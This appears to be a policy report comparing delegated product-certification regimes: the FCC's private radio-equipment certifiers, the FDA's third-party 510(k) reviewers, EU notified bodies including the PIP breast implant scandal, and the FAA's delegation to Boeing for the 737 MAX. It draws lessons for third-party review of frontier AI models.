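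If the baby monitor used a new kind of transmitter, the TCB might not be able to certify it alone. The FCC publishes a list of technologies whose test methods are not yet mature, and a TCB must seek "pre-approval guidance" before it certifies anything on the list. The TCB reviews the application, identifies the issues it needs guidance on, and completes the review as the FCC directs. It then submits the file with a request to grant the certificate. FCC staff can ask questions, call for a sample of the device or require more tests. The TCB, a private firm, still issues the certificate, but the FCC helps make the difficult part of the decision.

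After the monitor goes on sale, the TCB has to check that units being sold still match the one tested in the laboratory. TCBs do this for a sample of the products they have certified, with a quota of 5 percent of their certificates. The TCB can get its sample from the manufacturer, which could pick a good one, and a TCB that finds a fault may be exposing its own mistake, so a proper check would come from somebody else. SGS, a testing company, urged the FCC to choose the products for audit itself. In April 2026 the FCC agreed to take a more active role and told its engineers to replace the existing procedures, which date from 2022. It also wants to publish significant failures and give TCBs a way to report uncooperative manufacturers, or other TCBs whose checks seem deficient.

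### Speed and the agency's remaining queue

The FCC designated 13 TCBs in 2000, and manufacturers could at first apply either to one of them or to the agency, according to *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedure* (2000), a law firm's newsletter. The FCC hoped that this would bring products to market sooner and let it move staff to enforcement. It continued to review some devices itself. When it later proposed to hand over more of this work, ARRL, the American association of radio amateurs, urged it to move more slowly. The National Association of Broadcasters was also concerned about how well TCBs were performing. The FCC has since handed over the rest, and manufacturers can no longer apply to the agency.

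The number of devices makes it hard to imagine the FCC ending delegation. The agency said in 2024 that it delegates so that tens of thousands of authorizations a year can be reviewed efficiently. IB-Lenhardt's *FCC · Market Analysis* (2026), a count by a company that works in certification, found 43,131 records for 2025 and 18 active TCBs. The five largest TCBs handled about 47 percent of the records.

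FCC staff see only a small share of these devices before approval. The FCC gives two figures for its pre-approval work in 2025, 1,202 "items" and about 3,369 applications, and does not explain the difference. These are about 3 and 8 percent of IB-Lenhardt's total, so more than nine in ten devices probably reach the market on a private decision alone.

It is unclear how much time delegation saved, because the FCC's order gives no average review time from before the TCBs existed. The cases the FCC still reviews itself give some indication. Its cost-benefit estimate assumes that a pre-approval review takes two to six weeks, but the same order describes a queue that can last several months. These are the hardest cases, so the agency would presumably review an ordinary baby monitor faster. But if it had to review all 43,000 devices with its present staff, the queue would be far longer. That is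 a good argument for adding reviewers, but it does not show that private reviewers work faster than public ones.

The FCC has ordered its laboratory division to publish review times. It has also created a fast track for devices tested in the United States or in partner countries, with a shorter queue and fewer technologies that need guidance. It estimates that the fast track could save four weeks per application, and that the scheme will save applicants about $770,000 a year in engineers' time. The dollar figure leaves out the value of selling a product earlier, which is probably what manufacturers care about most. A laboratory qualifies based on its location, regardless of how accurate its past testing has been.

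### Laboratories under foreign control

Until 2025 a laboratory needed only to show that it could test accurately, and the FCC did not consider who owned it, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices*. Accreditation bodies did not consider national security either. Manufacturers could choose laboratories in China, and most did. In 2024, laboratories in the United States tested 3.6 percent of newly approved devices, and those in countries with recognition agreements tested another 12.5 percent.

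In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories, TCBs and accreditation bodies that a "prohibited entity" owns or controls. Prohibited entities include the governments of foreign adversaries and companies on several federal security lists. A stake of 10 percent or more counts as ownership or control, and reviewers must report any stake of 5 percent or more. The FCC reports that 23 laboratories had lost recognition, or failed to obtain or renew it, by April 2026. Some bore the names of Western testing companies, such as UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo).

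The ownership rule left most testing where it was, so on 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to exclude laboratories by location as well. Neenan's *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that Chinese laboratories had tested more than 82 percent of the new devices approved in 2025. From 1 December 2028 the FCC will recognize only laboratories in the United States or in "reciprocal economies", which have agreed to give American reviewers equal treatment. Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026) explains that Hong Kong qualifies but mainland China does not. The rule also excludes tests done in China by laboratories with headquarters in a reciprocal economy. Devices certified before the deadline can stay on sale without new tests.

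The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that laboratories see confidential information about products months before they go on sale. According to The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, he warned that the laboratories could steal designs or let insecure equipment into the country. The FCC also wants reviewers it can compel to answer questions. It complains that some foreign companies have escaped accountability by exploiting the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering legal papers abroad. In 2024 it proposed the maximum penalty for a Chinese doorbell camera manufacturer that it accused of making false statements in an application.

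None of this shows that Chinese laboratories made more mistakes than American ones. The FCC has taken action against some laboratories over allegedly false or incorrect results, but it has not published error rates by country. If the main danger is theft, the FCC may not need those rates, since a laboratory can steal a design and still test it accurately. A public overseer for AI would have a similar reason to ask who owns its reviewers, because they would handle models that nobody outside the developer had seen.

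The new rule could make review slower for several years. The FCC long let manufacturers concentrate testing in China, which it now considers unsafe, and about five in every six devices will need a laboratory somewhere else. Legal 500's *FCC To Vote On Limiting Equipment Authorization Testing* (2026), written before the vote, warns of higher testing costs and longer waits if the remaining laboratories run short of capacity. The shortage may begin before 2028, because the FCC recognizes laboratories for up to two years at a time and some in China may not renew, according to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026).

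The FCC has been more hesitant about commercial conflicts of interest. It considered stopping TCBs from reviewing test reports by laboratories with the same owner but declined to in April 2026. In October it asked for comments on the issue again. For most devices the TCB is the only reviewer that examines the laboratory's report before sale, so common ownership could remove much of the value of having two firms. People in the industry may also be reluctant to complain about a company they do business with. The Department of Justice raised this point, and the FCC accepted it and ordered its staff to set up a confidential channel for reports.

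When the FCC created the scheme in 1998, it acknowledged that the integrity of private certification would depend on how well the agency enforced its own rules. Nearly three decades later, it has little public evidence about how well the scheme works. One member of the public told the agency that he had found several non-compliant products on the American market, but his report cannot establish how often TCBs wrongly approve devices. The FCC's figures also don't show whether two TCBs would reach the same decision about the same device.

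### The FDA's private reviewers

Most medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which usually means it has the same purpose and similar technology. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way.

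The 1997 law lets manufacturers of eligible devices take a submission to a private reviewer instead of going straight to the FDA. It excludes permanent implants and devices that sustain or support life. The FDA sets the rules and accredits the reviewers, while the manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer. Reviewers may not sell regulatory advice, which removes one of the temptations that Short and Toffel associated with lenient monitoring.

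The private reviewer examines the file, gets the manufacturer to correct any deficiencies, and sends the FDA a recommendation. FDA staff then check whether the file contains everything they need. If anything is missing, they put the file on hold while the private reviewer obtains it. The FDA makes the final decision and by law has 30 days to do so, not counting time on hold. In Europe, private certifiers make the decision themselves.

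Few manufacturers use the scheme. Private reviewers handled 9.3 percent of 510(k) submissions at their peak in 2008 but only 2.4 percent in 2020. Over one 51-month period, the FDA accepted 347 submissions from them, or about 82 a year, according to *In Compliance Magazine*. The latest figures, from the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, run from October 2022 to March 2026 and show little sign of an increase in use. The figures for fiscal 2026 cover only six months because the fiscal year begins in October.

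| Fiscal year | Submissions accepted | Private review (average days) | On hold (average days) | FDA review (average days) | Total (average days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 102 | 26 | 31 | 158 |
| 2024 | 68 | 96 | 25 | 29 | 149 |
| 2025 | 67 | 74 | 27 | 41 | 141 |
| 2026, first half | 43 | 83 | 7 | 17 | 106 |

The FDA lists nine private reviewers, but two of them, Regulatory Technology Services and Third Party Review Group, accounted for 244 of the 255 submissions over three and a half years.

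### Review times against the agency's own

In fiscal year 2025, manufacturers that used the private route waited an average of 141 days for a decision, and one waited 409. The private reviewer spent an average of 74 days on the file, and the decision came an average of 68 days after the file reached the FDA. Comparing only the 68 days with the time for direct submissions makes the private route look faster than it is, because the FDA measures both from the day it receives the submission, which leaves out the private review.

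The FDA does not include an average time for direct submissions in this report, so the report does not show which route is faster. The agency's goal for a direct submission is 90 days, not counting time the manufacturer spends answering questions, and it met that goal for 89 percent of the submissions it received in fiscal year 2021. The 74 days for the private stage include time the manufacturer spends correcting its file, so the two figures are not comparable. Private review has not eliminated the FDA's own work. In fiscal year 2025 the agency took an average of 41 days to decide on files that a private reviewer had already approved, and it missed the 30-day limit in 29 percent of decided cases.

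Private reviewers seem to have become faster. In an earlier period that included fiscal year 2020, they took an average of 127 to 154 days, and one case took 836 days, according to In Compliance Magazine. By fiscal year 2025 the average was 101 days, including time on hold. The 2026 figures are better still, but 15 of that year's 43 submissions had no decision when the FDA compiled them. The average will probably rise as these are decided, because slow cases finish last.

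A manufacturer would also have had trouble predicting which reviewer would be quicker. Third Party Review Group's initial review took an average of 121 days in fiscal year 2024 and 54 the next year. Regulatory Technology Services averaged 84 and 85 days in the same years. Third Party Review Group, the smaller firm, received about two dozen submissions a year, so a few difficult ones could account for the change in its average.

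### Repeated reviews, refusals and recalls

FDA staff have often repeated the work of private reviewers, sometimes by contacting the manufacturer and going through the submission again. In 2017 the agency committed to eliminating routine repetition, and it published a plan the following year. Its performance report does not include a count of repeated reviews. The closest measure is how often FDA staff asked for more information, which was 64 times for the 233 submissions with a final outcome. By that measure, most submissions now go through without a hold, although staff may still review a submission thoroughly again without asking for more information.

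Private reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 cases. The FDA cleared 203 of the devices and refused nine. The other 21 submissions ended without a ruling, mostly because they were withdrawn. If the FDA's decisions were all correct, private reviewers wrongly recommended clearance in about 4 percent of the cases the agency decided. If the FDA would also have refused the other 21, the figure would be 13 percent of all cases.

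A reviewer that never recommends refusal may be captured by the manufacturers, but it may also be that weak submissions never reach the FDA. Manufacturers can correct mistakes during the private review, and those who cannot may give up. The report counts only submissions that the FDA accepted, so it does not show how many the private reviewers turned away. An overseer could obtain that number by requiring reviewers to report every file they receive. The figures also cannot be used to measure consistency between the two main firms, because the FDA does not give them the same submissions to review.

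At least one private reviewer has clearly been dishonest. In 2021 the FDA withdrew the accreditation of Accelerated Device Approval Services, which had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer and misled a client about its communications with the agency.

Recalls offer a rough test of whether private reviewers miss more dangers than the FDA does. The Institute of Medicine's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* (2011) found that recalled devices were more likely than others to have gone through private review. This is especially worrying because life-sustaining devices, which also had more recalls, are not eligible for private review, and their absence should have made the private reviewers' record look better.

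The finding is still weak evidence that private reviewers were careless. Errors in manufacturing processes caused 28.8 percent of the recalls, and a reviewer reading a submission can do little to prevent those. Problems with device design caused another 28.4 percent, where a better review might have helped. Eligible devices may also differ from the rest in ways that affect recalls. A fair comparison would match devices of the same type and count only recalls for faults visible in the submission. The data are 15 years old, and the FDA has since changed its rules on which devices are eligible.

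### Why private review spread in one field and stalled in the other

One explanation is that a laboratory can measure a radio signal against a limit, while someone has to judge whether a new medical device is similar enough to an old one. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the radio scheme itself, in which the FCC lets TCBs decide alone where test methods are mature and steps in where they are not. The FCC would have no reason to make this exception if private firms were simply better at reviewing radio equipment.

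But measurability cannot explain why private reviewers' share of 510(k) submissions fell by about three-quarters between 2008 and 2020, because medical devices did not become that much harder to judge in those years. Many devices also have to meet measurable requirements. The FDA recognizes nearly 1,500 technical standards, and manufacturers can use test results against them to support a claim of equivalence. The FDA also agreed with the private reviewer in 203 of the 212 cases it decided, so the need for judgement does not seem to have caused much disagreement, at least among the files that reached the agency.

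Duplicated review seems a better explanation for the low uptake. For an ordinary radio device, the TCB's decision is final, but a private medical reviewer can only make a recommendation. The manufacturer must then wait for a second review and may have to answer a second set of questions, so many companies would sensibly go straight to the FDA. Duplication gives manufacturers a clear reason to avoid private review, though proving that it caused the decline would require yearly counts of repeated reviews since 2008.

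Cost probably matters too, especially for small companies. In fiscal year 2023 the FDA charged $19,870 to review a 510(k) submission, but only $4,967 if the company was small. A private reviewer would struggle to undercut the lower fee for work that lasts two or three months. For large manufacturers, a month of lost sales could cost more than the full fee, so many would pay extra for a reliably faster route. Their absence from the private route suggests that they do not think it is reliably faster.

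The two agencies also gave manufacturers different choices. The FCC eventually stopped accepting applications itself, so the fact that TCBs handle all of them does not show that manufacturers prefer TCBs. The FDA continued to accept applications directly, so private reviewers have to compete with it. The FDA could have required manufacturers of simple devices to use private reviewers, but it would then have depended on firms whose work it did not trust enough to accept unchecked.

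Low volume makes this problem worse. By IB-Lenhardt's figures, the average active TCB issues about 2,400 certificates a year. The average private device reviewer sent the FDA about seven submissions in fiscal year 2025, and most sent none or very few. A firm with so little work will struggle to keep specialists or learn what the FDA expects. Its files are then more likely to need a second review, which gives manufacturers another reason to avoid it.

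These explanations are connected. The FCC could give up the final decision partly because most of its rules are measurable, and the FDA probably kept it because its rules are less measurable. Duplication and low volume followed from the FDA's choice. This is discouraging for AI, because test results for frontier models still depend heavily on how the evaluator sets up and scores the tests. An agency that let private AI reviewers decide alone would be handing over a great deal of judgement. If it rechecked every decision instead, developers would wait for two reviews, and the agency would need nearly as many specialists as it would without delegating.

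The FCC's pre-approval list is a possible compromise. Private reviewers could decide cases for which good tests exist, and the agency could give guidance on the others and shorten the list as testing methods improve. But at first, almost every frontier model would be on the list.

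## European medical devices: competing certifiers and the queue after reform

The European Union lets certifiers make the final decision on medical devices, a decision the FDA kept for itself. These certifiers, most of them private companies, are called notified bodies because a member state designates them and notifies the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays one of them, and its certificate lets the manufacturer sell the device across the European market. Under this system, a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years. The EU has since tightened its rules, and many manufacturers now wait more than a year for a certificate.

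### From designation to surveillance

EU law sets the essential requirements for a device, and European standards organizations write the technical details. As Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the law presumes that a device built to those standards meets the requirements. Manufacturers of low-risk devices can declare that their own products comply, but riskier devices need certification from a notified body.

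*État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires* (2012), a report by the French health ministry and Afssaps, then the country's device regulator, describes certification under the EU's 1993 medical device directive. Each country designated the notified bodies based there, but a manufacturer could hire one from anywhere in Europe. For the riskiest devices, the notified body examined the design file and audited the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for making every unit to the approved design. If both were satisfactory, it issued two certificates, and the manufacturer could then put the CE mark on the device and sell it across Europe. After that, the notified body audited the factory, usually once a year, and the manufacturer had to tell it about any change to the product, including its raw materials.

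National regulators could overrule a certificate only after the device was on sale, by inspecting the manufacturer, testing the product or banning it. They also received little information. A notified body had to tell its own country's authority which certificates it had granted, refused or withdrawn, but it sent its audit reports to the manufacturer, and the authority saw them only if it asked. American certifiers of radio equipment, by contrast, send the FCC all the test data behind each approval.

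A certificate from one country was valid in all of them, so a careless notified body could endanger patients in any of these countries, and a manufacturer that expected a strict review at home could look for an easier one abroad.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), founded in France in 1991, sold silicone breast implants around the world. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, its managers decided around 2000 to save money by using industrial silicone gel instead of the approved medical gel. PIP filled each implant with one gel or the other at random, so a woman could find out which she had only by having the implants removed. It kept large purchases of industrial gel out of its records and falsified invoices to make it appear that it had bought enough medical gel.

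PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design file and carry out surveillance afterwards. The directive allowed TÜV to make surprise visits but did not generally require them. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight assessments between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and report that TÜV never physically inspected the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* counts 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, and PIP stayed certified throughout.

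The auditors did look at some of PIP's purchase orders, which contained a strong clue. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a judgment by France's highest civil court, records that from 2002 PIP ordered too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making. In 2004 it ordered none. TÜV had examined the design file, which named the approved gel, in about March of that year. An auditor who compared PIP's gel purchases with its implant production would have seen that something was wrong. TÜV argued that this comparison was harder than it seems, because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier and might have been using up old stock. It also argued that auditors had no duty to make the comparison unless they already suspected the gel.

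TÜV's independence was also in doubt. Its French subsidiary supplied most of the auditors, who repeatedly found serious problems with sterilization and the handling of complaints. The courts found that the auditors played these problems down and recommended that PIP keep its certification. The subsidiary had done business with PIP since 1997 and had grown steadily closer to it. It also managed PIP's commercial relations with TÜV, including the fee, which gave its auditors an obvious reason to avoid conflict with PIP. TÜV denied that any of this showed a loss of independence. The courts held TÜV liable for negligence, although PIP had also deceived it.

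A public regulator, Afssaps, eventually found the fraud, although it had not inspected PIP since June 2001. In late 2009 it noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing more often, according to *Contexte de la décision de police sanitaire du 29 mars 2010* by ANSM, the agency that replaced it. Afssaps also received a tip-off, and PIP could not explain the ruptures. Two inspectors visited from 16 to 18 March 2010 and found that PIP was using a different gel from the one it had declared. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP l'ANSM à la barre*, one of them later testified that they had announced the visit because they were trying to understand the ruptures and did not suspect fraud. Afssaps suspended sales on 29 March. The inspectors' main advantage over TÜV may have been that they had a reason to check what was inside the implants.

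About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants when sales stopped, according to ANSM's *PIP Breast Implants* (2013). By the end of 2012, nearly 15,000 women had had their implants removed, and about 5,000 had had at least one fail. Ruptures occurred after an average of 6.3 years, whereas breast implants usually last more than ten. Cancer specialists found no added risk of cancer. Among the 10,900 women who had their implants removed purely as a precaution, 21 percent had a problem that nobody had detected, so a wrongly certified device can harm people without their knowing.

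Most of the victims lived outside France. PIP exported 84 percent of its output to 64 countries and sold about half a million faulty implants from 2001 to 2010, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP le TGI de Paris écarte la responsabilité du certificateur TÜV* puts the number of women affected worldwide at 300,000.

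### The certifier in court

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, and a court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. With no manufacturer to sue, many women sued TÜV.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued for €40,000 in Germany. The first court found she had not shown that her implants contained industrial gel or that TÜV had broken any rule. The appeal court held that TÜV had no duty to patients, because certification was meant to let manufacturers put their products on the market. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

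In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national law to decide when a patient can claim damages.

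A duty that begins only when there is evidence could encourage a certifier not to look for any. The French courts limited this problem by holding TÜV responsible for evidence in documents its auditors had already checked, but this took years. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) then held TÜV and its French subsidiary liable for a limited period starting on 1 September 2006. Other courts ruled in TÜV's favour in the meantime.

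In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld TÜV's liability. It agreed that a surprise visit in September 2006 would have exposed the fraud, because PIP took no particular care to hide its orders of industrial gel except during audits and would have had no time to hide the barrels. An earlier official French report doubted that even a surprise inspection would necessarily have uncovered such an elaborate deception, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fraude et défaillances le rapport PIP dévoile ses recommandations*.

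The Cour de cassation also thought that the Paris court had dated the start of TÜV's liability too late, since the missing gel orders had justified a surprise visit before 2006. Its companion ruling of the same day, *Arrêt n° 299* (2023), referred to a finding that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The court allowed claims from women outside the EU, because the CE mark inspires confidence there too.

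In January 2026, the Toulon court made the first final awards, ordering TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, EFE reports. Until then TÜV had paid only advances. In Kraakman's theory, a gatekeeper must have something to lose by approving carelessly. TÜV did, but its auditors could hardly have known that in 2004, when no court had settled whether a certifier owed patients anything. A law that delegates review of AI models could avoid this uncertainty by stating from the start whom a reviewer must compensate and for what.

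### A hip implant that did not exist

PIP had lied to its certifier, but in 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how notified bodies would handle a design whose dangers were visible in the file. Experts wrote up a fictitious metal-on-metal hip implant, based on one that regulators had banned. Undercover reporters then posed as the manufacturer's representatives and looked for a notified body to certify it.

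In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012), the *BMJ*'s investigations editor describes a meeting in Seoul with the company ITC in Asia. The company presented itself as the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body, with more than 1,000 clients and a "competitive" fee. One employee told the reporters, "We only focus on how to help our clients."

According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave provisional approval to an implant submitted in an undercover investigation. A representative of one said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and the fee depended partly on whether the product passed. In Turkey, which also certifies devices for the CE mark, two notified bodies reportedly offered to loosen their requirements to speed up approval.

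Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that ITC said it had complied with the law. SGS, another certifier, said its technical review would have caught the problem and the implant would not have received a CE mark. SGS may be right, since a provisional approval is not a certificate and the reporters never had a device to sell. The test also cannot show how many notified bodies would have behaved this way, because the reporters were looking for lenient ones. But a manufacturer with a bad product would also look for lenient ones, and would need a certificate from only one of them.

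### Longer waits under the 2017 regulation

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and began applying it in May 2021. Notified bodies had to qualify again, and experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess each candidate, which makes it harder for a lenient country to designate a weak one. Notified bodies must also make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples of its products, which closes a gap that PIP had exploited.

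The Commission has paid for regular surveys of the notified bodies since then. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports the latest results. The applications and certificates below are running totals under the new regulation. The 2026 count of notified bodies includes one that reviews only diagnostic tests, which fall under a separate regulation.

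| Date | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

In February 2026 there were nearly 15,000 more applications than certificates, but this difference does not measure the length of the queue. The applications include 9,724 for changes to existing certificates and some that manufacturers had withdrawn. One application can also lead to several certificates, and many of the certificates were not a manufacturer's first. Leaving out the changes and counting only first-time certificates gives about 23,200 applications and 9,700 certificates. This comparison is still rough, but it suggests that the queue is long.

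The backlog may be growing more slowly. In the year to February 2026, the notified bodies issued about 5,800 certificates, while the total number of applications rose by only 4,400, but some bodies changed how they counted applications, which lowered that total. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, an association that includes 41 of the notified bodies, shows about 5,000 applications and 4,300 certificates in 2025, a gap half as large as the year before.

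Most notified bodies say that a new certificate typically takes more than a year. Of those that had certified a quality system, 62 percent put the typical time at 13 to 18 months. Devices that also need a product certificate take longer, and 92 percent of the notified bodies that had issued both kinds reported more than a year. These percentages are shares of notified bodies, not applications, so a small notified body counts as much as a large one. The times are measured from the signing of the contract and exclude the wait between application and contract. That wait is less than two months in 65 percent of cases, but more than six months in about 5 percent.

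Notified bodies account for only part of this delay. On average, the file is with the manufacturer for 58 percent of the time, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of a 2025 survey. If a certificate takes 18 months, the notified body would have the file for about seven and a half months, including any time it sits waiting for review. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Adding reviewers would help less than the headline figures suggest unless manufacturers also submitted better files.

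Notified bodies had refused 989 applications by February 2026, about 3 percent of the total. The most common reasons were that the device fell outside the notified body's remit or that the file was incomplete. Failure to meet the requirements appears only under "other" reasons. As with the private reviewers in the American device programme, a low refusal rate does not by itself show that the reviewers are lenient.

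Manufacturers have also complained that their treatment varies from one notified body to another. The surveys show large differences in speed. For a quality system certificate, 30 percent of notified bodies usually take 6 to 12 months, while most of the others take longer. But the surveys don't show whether two notified bodies would reach the same decision about the same device. According to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, the Commission adopted another regulation in May 2026 to make notified bodies' work more consistent. It is too early to know whether the regulation has worked.

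The drawbacks of the stricter rules are easier to see than the benefits. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that a study for the Commission by the consultancy EY found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the new regulations. Some of those products may have been unsafe or barely profitable, but others were probably useful devices that patients can no longer get. The surveys of notified bodies do not measure whether the remaining devices are safer.

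### Extended deadlines and a new revision

The queue became a political problem because devices certified under the old directives needed new certificates to stay on sale, most of them by May 2024. In 2023, with thousands of applications waiting, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify for the extension, manufacturers generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between surveys.

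The extension kept hospitals from losing devices they relied on, but it also let devices stay on the market for years based on reviews under the system that had failed to stop PIP. A legislature that requires review of AI models before there are enough reviewers could face the same choice between delaying products and letting them through on older, weaker checks.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision to make the rules simpler and cheaper. Among other changes, it would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree to the proposal. Removing the limit should free reviewers for new applications, since they would no longer have to recertify every device on a fixed schedule. But the periodic reviews could become a formality. The breast implant maker PIP passed routine checks for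 more than a decade.

### Notified bodies in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to review some of the systems it classifies as high-risk. If an AI system is part of a product that already needs a notified body, such as a medical device, the review of the product also covers the Act's requirements. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems. The main exception is biometric identification, where a developer that has not fully applied the official standards must use a notified body.

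The AI Act's rules on designating notified bodies took effect in August 2025. Its requirements for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Notified bodies need those standards to know what to check. Notified bodies that review medical devices would also be taking on AI while they still had a backlog of ordinary devices.

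General-purpose models, which include frontier models, do not need a certificate from a notified body. Mandatory third-party evaluation of them remains controversial in Europe, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of these models directly. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The scientific panel of 60 experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. TNW notes that no more than three members may come from any one country, which should make it harder for a government to protect its own developers.

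Under these rules, a company needs a notified body's approval before it can sell software for reading mammograms on the European market, while the developer of a frontier model needs no such approval.

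## Aircraft certification: the FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

European device manufacturers have to hire an outside firm to certify their riskier products, but American aircraft manufacturers can do much of the equivalent work themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some of their employees to decide, on its behalf, whether a design meets federal rules. Flying became very safe under this system. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still considers the FAA a good model for regulating frontier AI.

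### Reviewers on the manufacturer's payroll

Before a new kind of aircraft can carry passengers, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the FAA's airworthiness standards, and the agency has to find that it does. A federal statute lets the FAA delegate the examinations, tests and inspections needed to issue a certificate to a qualified private person. The agency can rescind a delegation at any time.

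The FAA has used such delegates for more than 50 years. For most of that time it appointed them individually, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes a company to set up a unit of employees who act for the FAA. Suppose some of Boeing's engineers design and test a new wing flap. A colleague in the ODA unit, whom Boeing chooses, supervises and pays, compares the test report with the standard and signs the finding of compliance that an FAA engineer would otherwise have signed.

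Boeing had about 1,500 of these designees during the MAX's certification, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing managers stood between the designees and the FAA's experts, partly to limit the number of enquiries reaching the agency. The report quotes what an engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times: designees used to know that they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and "that check is no longer there".

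The FAA always keeps the final decision on the type certificate. It also chooses which findings to delegate, and is supposed to keep those that involve new or safety-critical designs. In practice it delegates most of the work. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. That was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Each task counts equally in these figures, whether it covers a seat belt or a flight-control computer, so they do not measure how much of the risk the FAA reviewed itself.

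The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, roughly one for every 60 designees, and only six of the engineers were senior. They also had to review any work the FAA had not delegated.

### MCAS and the late redesign

Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012, as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. The new model had larger engines in a different position, which made it handle differently in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose pointed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push down the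 nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that it did.

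In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A designee concurred. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator.

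Boeing had designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but test flights showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, less than a year before certification, two senior managers approved the most important change, a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

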